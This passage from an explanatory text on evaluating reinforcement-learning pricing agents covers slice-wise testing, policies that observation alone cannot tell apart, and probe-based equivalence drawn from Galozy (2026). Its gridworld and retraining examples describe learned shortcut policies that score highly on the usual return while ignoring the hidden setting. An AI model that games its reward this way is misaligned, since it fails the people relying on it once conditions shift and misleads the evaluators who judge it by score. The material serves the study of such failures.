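| 4 | 7,500 | 0.026 | 19% | 41% |
| 12 | 2,500 | 0.045 | 46% | 7% |
| 50 | 600 | 0.092 | 92% | under 0.01% |

An evaluator searching for failures across 12 slices can keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5% by testing each slice at the 0.42% level instead of 5%. But with this stricter threshold, a real local failure has to be larger before the test detects it.

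If the policy must instead pass an equivalence test in every slice, extra slices don't make it easier for a bad policy to pass, because it has at most a 5% chance of passing in the slice where it is bad. They do make it much harder for a good policy to pass. The last column is optimistic, because the 80% would fall as the slices got smaller.

It therefore makes sense to choose in advance a few slices where a mistake would do the most harm. The evaluator can also search freely through half of the seasons and test anything suspicious on the other half. As a guide to sample size, *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (2012) proves that the expected L1 error of k estimated shares is at most √(k/n), whatever the true shares are. With seven prices, 2,800 independent days in a slice are enough to keep the expected error to at most 0.05.

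### Policies that no amount of watching can separate

More data reduces sampling error, but it can't distinguish policies that act identically in every situation they reach, and there can be an enormous number of them. Suppose a frozen Q-learning firm chooses among 15 prices, remembers the last pair of prices, and has settled with its rival on one constant pair. It uses only one of the 225 rows in its table. Each of the other 224 rows could contain any of the 15 prices, so 15²²⁴ different policies, a number with 264 digits, would produce the same observed prices.

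An evaluator who waits long enough will probably see a rare situation. If it arises on one day in 10,000, the evaluator needs about 30,000 independent days for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it never arises, the evaluator has to create it, as economists do when they force a price cut.

Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, defines equivalence in terms of such interventions. A *probe* is an interaction that gives the agent some information before the test. The evaluator then presents the same observation o* after every probe and records how likely each action is. If R_π(p, o*) is policy π's action distribution after probe p, two policies are ε-equivalent for a set of probes 𝒫 when

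$$\sup_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\big\|R_{\pi_1}(p,o^*)-R_{\pi_2}(p,o^*)\big\|_1\le\epsilon.$$

The L1 distance between the two policies' responses must be at most ε even after the probe that separates them most. Galozy also measures how strongly a single policy depends on what it has learned, as the L1 distance between its responses after two different probes.

This dependence can disappear when policies are mixed. Suppose there are two cases in which a rival hotel posts 140 today and everything else the agent currently observes is the same. They differ only in whether the rival cut its price last week, which the agent remembers.

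| Policy | Price after no cut | Price after a cut | Distance between its responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punisher | 140 | 100 | 2 |
| Reverse punisher | 100 | 140 | 2 |
| Equal mixture | 100 or 140, half the time each | 100 or 140, half the time each | 0 |

Both original policies depend completely on the rival's past behaviour, but the mixture ignores it. Galozy proves that a mixture's distance is at most the weighted average of the original policies' distances. For example, a 70/30 mixture of these two policies has a distance of 0.8, below the limit of 2.

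Pooling results from several training runs creates the same kind of mixture. If half the runs produced punishers and half produced reverse punishers, the pooled responses would look as if no agent reacts to price cuts. Pooling can't create a reaction that no run has, as long as every run receives the same probes equally often. Ordinary traces may not meet that condition. If one agent always charges 100 and often faces price cuts, while another always charges 140 and rarely faces them, their pooled trace will show lower average prices after cuts even though neither agent reacts to them.

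The table also shows that a policy's responses can be far apart without being desirable. The reverse punisher scores 2, the same as the punisher, but it charges more after a cut. Comparing the two policies' responses to each probe reveals the difference.

Galozy shows the practical risk in a small gridworld where a hidden setting determines which of two goals gives the reward. One policy checks the setting first, while a shortcut policy always goes to the same goal. When that goal is the rewarded one in 90% of episodes, the shortcut policy gets a high return even though its response distance is 0. When the odds are reversed, its return drops sharply, while the policy that checks does about as well as before.

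Further training can weaken a useful response without lowering the usual score. In another experiment, Galozy trained agents to remember a hidden setting. Once their response distance exceeded 1.90, the agents continued training with one setting in 98% of episodes. The average distance over ten runs fell to 1.37. Return in the common setting stayed near its best, but performance fell when the rare setting became common.

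These environments are tiny, with two settings and obvious probes. In a hotel market, the evaluator would have to choose among price cuts that vary in size, length, timing and the number of rooms left. Each extra probe needs its own data, and the largest of many noisy distances tends to be too high, so adding probes has the same drawbacks as adding slices. The equivalence also holds only for the chosen probes. Two agents that respond identically to a one-day price cut may respond differently to a week-long one.
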